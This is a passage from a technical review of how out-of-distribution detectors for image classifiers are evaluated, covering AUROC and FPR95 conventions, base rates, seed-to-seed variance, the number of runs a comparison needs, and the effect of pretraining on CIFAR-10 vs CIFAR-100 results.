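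A detector's lead in one direction is weak evidence of how it will perform in the other. NAC and the KAN detector slightly outperform KNN on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 but trail MSP by more than five points on the reverse. The standard scores stay close together on the reverse. In results from October 2026 for one CIFAR-100 network, *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) lists 79.59% for MSP, 79.95% for energy and 78.05% for KNN.

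### What a threshold does to the same detector

In Aathreya and Canavan's experiments, MSP has a respectable AUROC of 86.45% but an FPR95 of 65.95%. They treat ID images as the positive class, so a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepts about two thirds of CIFAR-100 images as in-distribution.

The two numbers are compatible because the AUROC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, even though few people would run a detector that flags half of its familiar inputs. The part of the curve with a false-alarm rate below 5% can contribute at most 5 of the 100 points, and here it contributes fewer than 2.

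The test also contains as many foreign images as familiar ones, which real use rarely will. Suppose that 1% of inputs are OOD. Out of 10,000 inputs, MSP at this threshold would produce:

| | 100 OOD inputs | 9,900 ID inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34 | 495 |
| Accepted | 66 | 9,405 |

Only 34 of the 529 flagged inputs are foreign, about 6%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD and the detector flags a share $t$ of them and a share $f$ of ID inputs, then the share of flags that are correct is

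$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

On the benchmark's even mix, the same detector at the same threshold has a precision of 87%. When only 1% of inputs are OOD, even a detector that caught every OOD image while flagging 5% of the in-distribution ones would have a precision of only 17%. For half of its flags to be right, a detector must flag OOD inputs at 99 times the rate it flags in-distribution ones. If it catches 34% of the OOD inputs, it can flag only 0.34% of the in-distribution ones. Neither the AUROC nor the usual FPR95 measures how it performs at that false-positive rate.

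Unlike AUPR, AUROC does not depend on the ratio of ID to OOD images, so researchers can use it to compare results from test sets of different sizes. Aathreya and Canavan sampled one OOD image for every five ID images, which makes the chance level for AUPR 83% with ID as the positive class and 17% with OOD as the positive class. MSP scored 96.49% and 53.15%, respectively.

### Two meanings of FPR95

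Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that papers differ on which class they treat as positive, and that some don't specify it. They list Hendrycks and Gimpel among those who treat ID images as positive, but Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedent for treating OOD images as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel computed AUPR with each class as positive, which may explain the two readings. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also count the first OpenOOD release as ID-positive, whereas version 1.5 is OOD-positive, so FPR95 would measure different quantities in the two releases.

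The choice of threshold convention can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated several detectors with an identical AUROC of 84.68%. One had an error rate of 46.34% when the threshold caught 95% of OOD images and 80.14% when it accepted 95% of ID images. Another had error rates of 60.80% and 46.46% under the same two conventions.

Something similar happens with real detectors. In the ID-positive figures of Aathreya and Canavan, energy has a lower FPR95 than MSP on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 (55.2% against 65.95%), although its AUROC is also lower. In OpenOOD v1.5's figures, which Park and colleagues reproduce as averages over six OOD sets, MSP has the lower FPR95 (37.21% against 48.24%). The networks and OOD sets differ as well as the choice of positive class, so that choice may not explain the whole reversal. It does mean that the two pairs of numbers are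 not directly comparable in one table.

The ID-positive version has a practical advantage because an engineer can find the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images without seeing any OOD images. The OOD-positive version needs a sample of OOD images to set its threshold, and no such sample exists in deployment.

### How far apart the scores are

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also criticize AUROC itself. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, it cannot distinguish a detector that scores in-distribution images near 0 and out-of-distribution images near 1 from one that scores both groups near 0.5 without overlap. Both detectors have an AUROC of 100%, but a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors with the second.

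They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) instead. For scores between 0 and 1, they plot the share of ID images flagged as OOD and the share of OOD images missed as the threshold moves from 0 to 1, then average the areas under the two curves. Lower is better. Two of their simulated detectors with a perfect AUROC have AUTCs of 5.17% and 42.72%.

A little calculus shows what the metric measures. The area under the first curve equals the mean score of the ID images, and the area under the second equals one minus the mean score of the OOD images. Hence

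$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar S_{\text{OOD}} - \bar S_{\text{ID}})}{2}$$

AUTC is computed from the difference between two averages, so it depends on the scale of the scores, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. The six images from the worked AUROC example, with ID scores of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.01 and OOD scores of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.03, have an AUTC of 39.7%. Squaring every score raises it to 43.3%, even though squaring the threshold as well would leave every decision unchanged. Energy and KNN distances have no natural range from 0 to 1, so they need rescaling first, and the result depends on the rescaling method. For these reasons, AUTC seems a poor replacement for AUROC.

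Their point about thresholds still holds. Benchmarks treat each OOD dataset as a separate problem with its own best threshold, but a deployed detector uses one threshold for everything. They tested two CIFAR-10 models, one with the ODIN detector and one trained with SNGP, and used CIFAR-100 to choose the threshold at which the two error rates are equal.

| | ODIN | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Both error rates on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 at that threshold | 19.56% | 16.22% |
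| SVHN images missed at that threshold | 17.00% | 0.77% |
| SVHN images missed when the threshold flags 5% of CIFAR-10 | 50.92% | 4.95% |

The ODIN model must flag a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images to miss no more than a fifth of the CIFAR-100 images. Relaxing the threshold so that it flags a more tolerable 5% of CIFAR-10 images makes it miss half of the house-number images, which are supposed to be the easy case. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold from ID data or a separate validation set of OOD images, then keeping it fixed across all test sets.

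### Familiar images that the classifier gets wrong

AUROC counts every flagged CIFAR-10 image as an error, even if the classifier mislabeled it. If the network labels a cat as a dog with 40% confidence, most users would want that image flagged, but a detector gets a higher AUROC by treating it as in-distribution.

This effect is small for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on clean labels. Such a classifier gets only about 5% of the test images wrong, so raising $A_{\text{wrong}}$ from 50% to 100% would add just 2.5 points to the AUROC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues (2024) made the effect visible by training on unreliable labels. They trained three kinds of network on 22 sets of labels, some clean and some with up to 40% of the labels wrong, and ran 20 post-hoc detectors on every resulting classifier. With 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC across all models dropped by more than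 five points.

Only four detectors had a median $A_{\text{wrong}}$ of at least 60%: Gram matrices, Mahalanobis distance in its last-layer and multi-layer forms, and ViM, which combines the energy score with a measure of how far the features deviate from their usual directions. None of the other 16 exceeded 55%. All four use the network's features, which depend less on the predicted label than the network's probabilities do.

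Picking a detector for CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 on this basis would be a mistake, because the OOD images in that study were things like house numbers, food and satellite photographs, and none came from CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, Canevaro and colleagues report an AUROC of 58.33% for Gram matrices and 61.29% for multi-layer Mahalanobis distance, both near the bottom of their table. These detectors can separate misclassified cat images from satellite photographs, but they struggle to separate cat images, whether or not they are classified correctly, from images of leopards.

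Misclassified images also change the base-rate example. At 94.3% accuracy, the classifier gets about 564 of the 9,900 familiar inputs wrong, more than five times the number of foreign inputs. If MSP flags these errors at the same rate as foreign inputs, they make up about 192 of the 495 "false alarms". Counting them as useful raises the share of useful flags from 6% to 43% (226 of 529). This is a rough estimate, because an $A_{\text{wrong}}$ of 50% doesn't guarantee equal rates at any particular threshold.

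### Metrics that count both kinds of failure

Failure detection counts an accepted image as a failure if it is either a misclassified familiar image or a foreign image. The usual metric is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The system accepts inputs one by one, from most to least confident. Coverage is the share of all inputs accepted so far, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that are failures. AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

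*RAT* (2025) uses AURC as its main metric for finding misclassified images and multiplies it by 1,000 because the values are small. One classifier in its comparison, with 97.36% accuracy, gets 3.09. Ranking the images at random would give an AURC equal to the error rate, which is 26.4 on the same scale.

If the classifier also gets the blurry cat wrong in the six-image example, the cat, wolf, lamp and orchid all count as failures, and only the ship and truck are successes. The same scores now correctly order seven of eight pairs, compared with seven of nine for OOD detection, and the only remaining error comes from the wolf's high confidence.

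| Inputs accepted, most confident first | Failures so far | Share of accepted inputs | Share of all six inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| + wolf | 1 | 50% | 17% |
| + truck | 1 | 33% | 17% |
| + cat | 2 | 50% | 33% |
| + lamp | 3 | 60% | 50% |
| + orchid | 4 | 67% | 67% |
| **Average** | | **43%** | **31%** |

The third column gives AURC, which is very sensitive to failures near the top of the list because it divides the failures at each cutoff by only the inputs above it. Swapping the wolf and the truck would lower AURC by 8.3 points. The last column gives the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which divides by all inputs. The same swap would lower AUGRC by 2.8 points, as would swapping any other failure with the success just below it.

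For a large test set, AUGRC has a simple form. Let $a$ now be the share of all inputs that the classifier answers correctly, with every OOD input counting as wrong, and let $A_f$ be the AUROC for telling failures from successes:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The second term remains even when the detector is perfect, because at full coverage the system accepts every failure. It therefore sets a floor on the AUGRC. With 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, $a$ is 47.5% and the floor is 13.8%. If only 1% of the images come from CIFAR-100, the floor is 0.2%. An AUGRC means little unless researchers also state the share of OOD inputs, which they can leave out when they report an AUROC.

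*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) ranked 22 scores by AURC and AUGRC on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. One ranking tested the scores on OOD images against correctly classified ID images only, and a separate ranking tested them on misclassified images. Scores based on class probabilities, such as MSP, were best at finding misclassified images on both a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a Vision Transformer. For near-OOD images, energy and the maximum logit did best on the convolutional network, and no single family of scores did best on the transformer.

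Their OOD sets do not include CIFAR-100, so the near-OOD ranking may not hold for CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. The misclassification ranking needs no OOD images, so it is more likely to carry over. Misclassifications also make up most of the failures when OOD inputs are rare. In the example with 1% OOD inputs, 564 of the 664 failures are misclassified in-distribution images.

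## How much results change when training is repeated

Every AUROC quoted so far comes from one trained network or an average over a few. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights, the order of the images and how each one is cropped, and the seed determines them. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds reach nearly the same accuracy, so a single training run can seem sufficient, and the first version of OpenOOD used only one.

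Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, checked whether OOD scores are as stable as accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 classifiers were ResNets, mostly the very deep ResNet-152. They tested seven post-hoc detectors, including two versions of the local outlier factor (LOF), which flags an image whose neighbourhood in feature space is sparser than those of its neighbours.

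### Ten seeds

In the main experiment, Szyc and colleagues trained the ResNet ten times and changed nothing but the seed. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.73%, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. The AUROCs on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 were:

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation | Best run minus worst | Place among the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.77% | 0.42 | 1.29 | 1st in every run |
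| Maximum logit | 87.74% | 0.42 | 1.28 | 2nd in every run |
| MSP | 85.87% | 0.42 | 1.34 | 3rd in every run |
| KNN | 64.27% | 7.68 | 24.13 | 4th to 7th |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.94% | 6.84 | 21.53 | 4th to 6th |
| LOF, Euclidean distance | 60.15% | 3.82 | 13.09 | 4th to 6th |
| LOF, cosine distance | 57.76% | 3.38 | 9.07 | 4th to 7th |

The scores of the three logit-based detectors barely change, but KNN's score rises or falls by up to 24 points depending on a number that most papers don't report.

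Szyc and colleagues conclude that choosing the seed could put the detectors in almost any order. Their results support this for their other OOD set, SVHN, but not for CIFAR-100. On SVHN, KNN came first in some runs and last in others, with 50 points between its best and worst. On CIFAR-100, no feature-based detector overtook a logit-based one in any run, and energy, maximum logit and MSP always kept the same order. KNN always trailed the logit-based detectors there, by a margin that depended on the seed.

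FPR95 varies more than AUROC when training is repeated. Converting the true negative rates in the supplement gives an FPR95 of 59.6% for energy and 71.4% for MSP, each with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, more than three times the spread of their AUROCs. But energy's lead over MSP is also larger, at 11.8 points compared with 1.9 for AUROC, so FPR95 separates these two detectors more clearly.

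### Other details of the experiment

Szyc and colleagues then varied other things that papers often leave out.

**Stopping epoch.** They saved the network after every epoch (one pass through the training images) and ran all the detectors on each copy. Once accuracy had levelled off, the scores on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 were fairly steady and the detectors' ranking stayed the same. On SVHN the scores swung enough from one epoch to the next to change the ranking. *Average of Pruning* (2023) found similar swings in AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 on six far-OOD sets, so scores may vary less between epochs on the near-OOD pair than on far-OOD sets.

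**Train/test split.** This experiment pooled the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and split them again at random ten times. Energy averaged 88.57% with a standard deviation of 0.50, and KNN averaged 82.05% with a standard deviation of 4.06. The three logit-based detectors again kept the same order in all ten runs. KNN's average is 18 points higher than in the seed experiment, although both supposedly used the same architecture. Accuracy was also higher, at 94.41%, by about six times the spread between seeds. The two experiments probably differed in something besides the split.

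**Implementation and augmentation.** Programmers adapt ResNet, which was designed for large photographs, to 32×32 images in different ways, so two networks called ResNet can differ. Szyc and colleagues trained three public versions, all ResNet-101 or ResNet-110. They also trained a ResNet with six augmentation strategies, which are ways of randomly altering the training images.

| Network | Accuracy | MSP | Energy | KNN |
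|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation A | 94.50% | 87.83% | 88.23% | 86.37% |
| Implementation B | 93.64% | 86.52% | 86.81% | 88.58% |
| Implementation C | 92.91% | 84.79% | 84.14% | 86.90% |
| No augmentation | 83.64% | 78.52% | 81.10% | 67.50% |
| Affine (shifts, rotations) | 94.76% | 88.92% | 89.81% | 88.23% |
| Crop and pad | 94.01% | 87.93% | 88.81% | 87.17% |
| Colour changes | 87.98% | 82.45% | 84.48% | 81.08% |
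| Blanked-out patches | 89.27% | 83.45% | 85.81% | 59.36% |
| MixUp | 89.41% | 82.18% | 70.73% | 66.80% |

KNN beats energy on implementations B and C, which it did not do with any seed in the main experiment. MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, lowers energy's score by 19 points relative to affine augmentation but MSP's by only seven, so MSP comes first with MixUp. Higher accuracy tends to go with better detection, but KNN scores worst with blanked-out patches, even though that network is more accurate than the one trained with colour changes. Each row seems to be a single network, so the smaller differences in KNN's scores could easily be due to the seed.

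The choice of OOD images mattered least of all the factors Szyc and colleagues tried. They tested one trained ResNet on 100 random draws of 10,000 images from the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images. Across these draws, the gap between the highest and lowest AUROC was 0.69 points for energy and 1.50 for KNN. The column headings for this test appear to be swapped in the main paper, but the supplement labels them clearly.

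### Why OpenOOD's runs agree so much better

Zhang and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 three times for OpenOOD v1.5. The standard deviation of the score averaged over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet was 0.20 points for KNN, 0.25 for MSP, 0.46 for energy and 2.40 for Mahalanobis distance. KNN also had the best average score of the four, but in the ten-seed experiment it trailed energy by 23 points. On CIFAR-100 alone, KNN scored close to 90% in OpenOOD and 64% in the ten-seed experiment.

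The small number of runs is a plausible explanation, because a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very imprecise. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With ten runs, the interval is 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

| | Estimate | 95% interval for the true spread |
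|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, OpenOOD, 3 runs | 2.40 | 1.2 to 15 |
| Mahalanobis, Szyc and colleagues, 10 runs | 6.84 | 4.7 to 12 |
| KNN, OpenOOD, 3 runs | 0.20 | 0.1 to 1.3 |
| KNN, Szyc and colleagues, 10 runs | 7.68 | 5.3 to 14 |

So the two studies' results are broadly consistent on how variable Mahalanobis distance is, but not on KNN. If KNN's true spread were 7.68, three runs would be as close together as OpenOOD's only about once in 1,500 attempts. Averaging over two OOD sets may reduce the spread a little, but not by a factor of 38.

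Szyc and colleagues attribute the variation to the number of features relative to the number of training images. A classifier only has to separate the classes, and its accuracy changes little with retraining. Feature-based detectors also need to know how each class is distributed. The ResNet in their study represents each image with about 2,000 features, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. OpenOOD's ResNet-18 has only 512 features, so a covariance matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, compared with 2.1 million for 2,048 features.

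Scarcity of training images may not fully explain the variation between networks. All ten networks in the seed experiment were trained on the same images, so scarcity could amplify a difference between them but could not create one. The paper's CIFAR-100 classifier, a MobileNet, has only 500 training images per class, a tenth of CIFAR-10's number, yet its KNN score on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 1.53 points. MobileNet's features are narrower than the ResNet's, but not close to ten times narrower.

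Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured what a finite sample does when the network stays fixed. They froze the network, redrew the reference images from which a detector computes its class centres, and recorded how much each test image's score moved over 200 redraws. For a detector that uses the distance to the nearest class centre, leaving out a term that matters only for some images, the result is close to

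$$\text{std}[s(x)] \approx \frac{\sigma_c(u)}{\sqrt{n_c}}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of reference images in the nearest class, and $\sigma_c(u)$ is how widely that class's features spread in the direction $u$ from its centre to the test image. The formula has no fitted constants, and it explained 92% of the variance in the measured instability on five CIFAR-10 classes with 400 reference images each. With 5,000 images per class, the score would move by about 1.4% of the class's own spread, which is too little to shift an AUROC by 24 points. The formula doesn't cover the full Mahalanobis distance, which also inverts a covariance matrix and is more sensitive to scarce data. For detectors that skip that step, scarcity is an unlikely explanation, so the features themselves must change a lot between seeds.

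The remaining possible explanations are the implementation and the training recipe. Zhang and colleagues train for a fixed 100 epochs with a learning rate that falls smoothly to zero, and choose the best checkpoint and detector settings on validation images. Szyc and colleagues stop once the training loss has not improved for ten epochs. Their three alternative implementations gave KNN scores of 86% to 89%, all about three standard deviations above the ten-seed average, so the low ten-seed scores look like a property of that particular ResNet and recipe. Nobody has changed one factor at a time, so it's impossible to say which one is responsible.

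OpenOOD's table also shows that a feature-based method can give stable results when training is repeated. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class. It had a spread of 0.28 across the same three networks, compared with 2.40 for the plain Mahalanobis distance. The spread was 4.83 for Gram matrices and 1.85 for ODIN, which is logit-based.

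### Ten more ResNet-18s

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained ten ResNet-18s and ten Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 for *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their OOD sets did not include CIFAR-100, so the results are not direct evidence about CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100. They do show how stable each detector is across more than three small ResNets. The table gives the standard deviation of each detector's AUROC over the ten ResNet-18s, in points.

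| OOD set | MSP | Energy | KNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.53 | 3.53 | 1.84 | 3.45 |
| LSUN | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 9.22 |
| iSUN | 1.34 | 1.44 | 0.78 | 16.96 |
| Textures | 0.66 | 1.19 | 0.36 | 11.63 |
| Places365 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 4.24 |

KNN varies less than energy on all five sets. OpenOOD's tiny spread for KNN was therefore probably not luck, and the large spread that Szyc and colleagues found does not carry over to a ResNet-18. A version of Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers is erratic here too. On iSUN, seven of the ten networks scored above 90%, and one scored 44.85%, which is worse than guessing.

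The Wide ResNets are further evidence against feature dimension as the main cause. They have more features than the ResNet-18 (640 versus 512), yet the spread of the Mahalanobis score on iSUN is 0.60, compared with 16.96 for the ResNet-18. The spread is also smaller on every other set except SVHN.

Fang and colleagues explain the differences through the loss landscape, the surface that shows a network's loss for every possible setting of its weights. Training finds a low point on this surface for CIFAR-10 images, and different seeds lead to different low points. Training selects only for low loss on CIFAR-10, so the loss on out-of-distribution images can be high or low. This explanation describes the variation more than it predicts it, since it doesn't explain why KNN's results vary little and Mahalanobis distance's vary widely across the same ten networks.

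The ranking of methods also changed between networks. On SVHN, ODIN had a lower FPR95 than MSP on the fourth network (55.85% against 66.45%) but a higher one on the ninth (72.09% against 67.52%), so a paper that trained only one of these networks could have reported either method as the clear winner.

Fang and colleagues propose averaging the logits or features of several networks before computing the score. With eight ResNet-18s, the Mahalanobis FPR95 on SVHN fell from 24.66% to 3.81%. Its standard deviation also fell, from 12.72 to 0.52, but this overstates the gain in stability. They drew three groups of eight from the same ten networks, so any two groups shared at least six members and their results were bound to be similar. Averaging also lowered KNN's AUROC on LSUN from 93.81% to 91.05%, perhaps because features in the same position in different networks have no particular relation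 to each other.

### Sampling error in the test set

Retraining is not the only source of noise. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 and 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images are themselves samples, and a different 20,000 would give a slightly different AUROC even for the same network. With $A$ for the AUROC as a fraction and $n$ images on each side, a standard approximation is

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{A}{2-A} + \frac{2A^2}{1+A} - 2A^2\right)$$

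At $A = 0.88$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the bracket is 0.0607, which gives a standard error of 0.25 points. As a rough check, the AUROC for energy had a standard deviation of 0.13 points across random draws of OOD images, or about 0.15 after correcting for the overlap between draws from a pool of only 50,000. If the ID images contribute the same variance, the total standard deviation is about 0.2 points.

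Retraining doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of test images, because every run uses the same ones. This error makes the second decimal place of a reported score less reliable, but it hardly affects a comparison between two similar detectors, which tend to make mistakes on the same images.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two methods differ by $\delta$ points on average, and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across its own independently trained networks. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of runs per method is then roughly

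$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a half-point gap between two methods would take about a dozen runs per method at energy's spread of 0.42, after a small-sample correction, and about 3,700 at KNN's spread of 7.7. Fang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in 46 minutes on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, a dozen runs of each method would take 18 hours, and 3,700 of each would take almost eight months.

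Post-hoc detectors can avoid most of this cost, because any number of them can score the same trained network. The question is then how much the difference between two detectors varies from network to network. If the detectors have spreads $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and their scores have correlation $\rho$ across networks, the spread of the difference is

$$\sigma_d = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}, \qquad n \approx 7.85\,\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

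If two detectors similar to energy each have a spread of 0.42 points across training runs, and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, $\sigma_d$, is 0.19 points. Testing both detectors on the same four networks is then enough to find a half-point gap between them, while training separate networks for each detector would take 24.

In an extreme example from the ten-seed table, energy and the maximum logit differ by 0.03 points on average. Confirming that difference with separately trained networks would take about 3,000 runs for each detector. When both were tested on the same ten networks, energy did better on all ten. If the two detectors were equally good, one of them would win all ten comparisons only about once in 500 tries. The difference is real but far too small to matter.

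Evaluating two scores on the same trained networks makes their difference easier to measure only if the scores rise and fall together. Even then, the standard deviation of the difference is at least the difference between the two scores' standard deviations, which is 7.3 points for KNN and energy on that ResNet. Detecting a half-point gap between them would therefore take more than 1,600 networks, though the actual gap of 23 points can be detected with very few.

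The larger counts apply to methods that change training, such as outlier exposure or SNGP, because these methods need their own networks. The same counts apply equally when comparing AUROCs from two papers.

### Three networks for the whole field

Many researchers now download OpenOOD's three trained ResNet-18s and run a new detector on them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) does this for both CIFAR datasets, for example. All the detectors are tested on the same networks, which is the right design. But with only three networks, one detector's average lead over another must be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of that lead across the networks to pass a 5% significance test. Leads of a few tenths of a point rarely pass. Because these papers all use the same three networks, a detector that happens to suit them will keep scoring well, and agreement between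 papers is not independent confirmation.

Some detectors add randomness of their own. Canevaro and colleagues initialise a small extra network at random. To separate this randomness from the variation between classifiers, they repeated the whole CIFAR-10 benchmark with five initialisations. The standard deviation was 0.05 points across initialisations and 0.53 across the three classifiers, so rerunning only the detector would have understated the variation about tenfold.

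### Later work

Nobody seems to have repeated the ten-seed experiment on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 in 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which runs 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50s. Each was trained differently, with one seed per method, so the study measures the effect of the training method but not of the seed. The ImageNet results of Fang and colleagues suggest how large the seed's effect can be. Across five ResNet-50s that differed only in their seed, the standard deviation of AUROC was 0.3 to 0.7 points for energy and 1.1 to 8.5 points for Mahalanobis distance, depending on the OOD set. A two-point difference between training methods is therefore probably real for energy but could be due to the seed for Mahalanobis distance.

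Outside OOD detection, other measures can also vary much more than accuracy when training is repeated. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds for certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes won't alter the prediction. The paper contrasts this with an earlier result for ImageNet accuracy, which varied by 0.1% over 50 seeds.

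## Architecture, training method and pretraining

Changing a network's training method and data can change a logit-based score's result on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 by more than ten points, while retraining a ResNet with a new seed changes it by about one. Small networks trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images give results at the low end of the range. *MahaVar* (2026), which proposes a variant of the Mahalanobis score, reports a baseline AUROC of 86.10% and FPR95 of 61.86% for MSP on a ResNet-18.

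### Learning from CIFAR-10 alone

A network can learn image features with or without class labels, so researchers can measure what the labels contribute. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with two versions of a contrastive loss. Without labels, the loss pulls together the features of two randomly altered copies of the same photograph and pushes other pairs apart. With labels, it also pulls together copies of different photographs from the same class. The table gives the AUROC of KNN on the resulting features, averaged over three training runs.

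| OOD images | Without labels | With labels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.97% | 90.94% | 9.0 |
| SVHN | 88.08% | 97.82% | 9.7 |
| Textures | 78.29% | 92.89% | 14.6 |
| Places365 | 86.91% | 92.65% | 5.7 |
| LSUN, resized | 85.89% | 92.81% | 6.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 93.21% | 94.97% | 1.8 |

At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the labels cut the share of CIFAR-100 images accepted from 71.8% to 53.2%.

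This is slightly at odds with Li and colleagues' argument that a classifier can be trained without learning what separates its classes from everything else. The CIFAR-10 labels contain no information about how a cat differs from a leopard, yet training with them adds nine points. A plausible reason is that it groups the cat images into a compact cluster. Without labels, cat images are scattered through feature space, and a leopard image can easily land among them.

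Du and colleagues formalise this with a graph. Its points are all the altered copies of the training images, and the edge between copies $x$ and $x'$ has the weight

$$\zeta_{xx'} = \phi_u \, \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[T(x|\bar x)\,T(x'|\bar x)\big] + \phi_l \sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_{\bar x, \bar x' \in \text{class } i}\big[T(x|\bar x)\,T(x'|\bar x')\big]$$

Here $T(x|\bar x)$ is the probability that altering the photograph $\bar x$ produces $x$, and $\phi_u$ and $\phi_l$ are fixed coefficients. The $\phi_u$ term links altered copies of the same photograph. The $\phi_l$ term, which needs labels, links altered copies of any two photographs in the same class. Minimising the contrastive loss is equivalent to taking the leading eigenvectors of the normalised weight matrix as features. This equivalence leads to a lower bound on how much labels reduce the error of a linear classifier that separates ID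 from OOD features. The bound grows as the links between OOD and ID images get stronger, so labels should help most on near-OOD data.

The linear classifiers matched the prediction. Labels lowered the error from 0.24 to 0.10 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.01 to zero on SVHN, where there was hardly any error to remove. The KNN results don't match it, since labels helped more on SVHN and Textures than on CIFAR-100. They don't contradict the theory, which covers only linear classifiers, but they do limit how far it applies to the detectors people actually use.

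Replacing the ordinary classification loss with a contrastive one seems to help less than using labels does. The contrastive result of 90.94% is about a point above the 89.73% that Canevaro and colleagues list for KNN on ordinary ResNet-18s, and the standard deviation across the three contrastive runs was 1.17 points. Winkens and colleagues reported a larger gain from contrastive training, 92.9% against a published 86.4% for MSP, so the gain depends on the training recipe.

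Outlier exposure gives similar results. Du and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from 300,000 random images and then tested it on CIFAR-100. It reached 92.42% on features learned with labels and 86.65% on features learned without them. Training it on CIFAR-100 images instead raised the result with labels only to 92.83%. Both results with labels are close to the 93.3% that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich reported. For small networks without pretraining, the best of these methods reach about 93%.

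### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Fort and colleagues got much higher scores in 2021. They took public networks pretrained to classify the photographs in ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-10. They left out data augmentation because the features were better without it. They then scored the images with MSP and the last-layer Mahalanobis distance.

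The networks differ in how they combine information from different parts of an image. BiT is a ResNet and uses convolutions, which each cover a small neighbourhood of the image. ViT-B/16 is a Vision Transformer, which uses attention to relate each image patch to all the others. The hybrid puts a ResNet-50 in front of a transformer, and MLP-Mixer uses only fully connected layers.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MSP | Mahalanobis |
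|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 97.47% | 85.87% | 95.52% |
| BiT, ResNet-101 (three times wider) | 97.36% | 85.34% | 94.55% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 97.58% | 96.28% | 97.85% |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.10% | 97.68% | 98.42% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 hybrid | 98.70% | 97.75% | 98.52% |

The BiT ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/16 differ by about half a point in accuracy but by almost 12 points in MSP AUROC. Misclassified CIFAR-10 images can't account for the MSP gap, because BiT gets only 2.5% of the test images wrong. Even if BiT ranked all of those images below every CIFAR-100 image and the ViT ranked all of its own mistakes perfectly, a gap of 9.5 points would remain on the images that both classify correctly.

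BiT's maximum softmax probability is no better at detecting CIFAR-100 images than that of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, even though BiT is more accurate and was pretrained on millions more images. Its Mahalanobis score is far better than any result from the small networks. BiT's features evidently contain much of the information needed to recognise a CIFAR-100 image, but its ten output probabilities don't reflect it.

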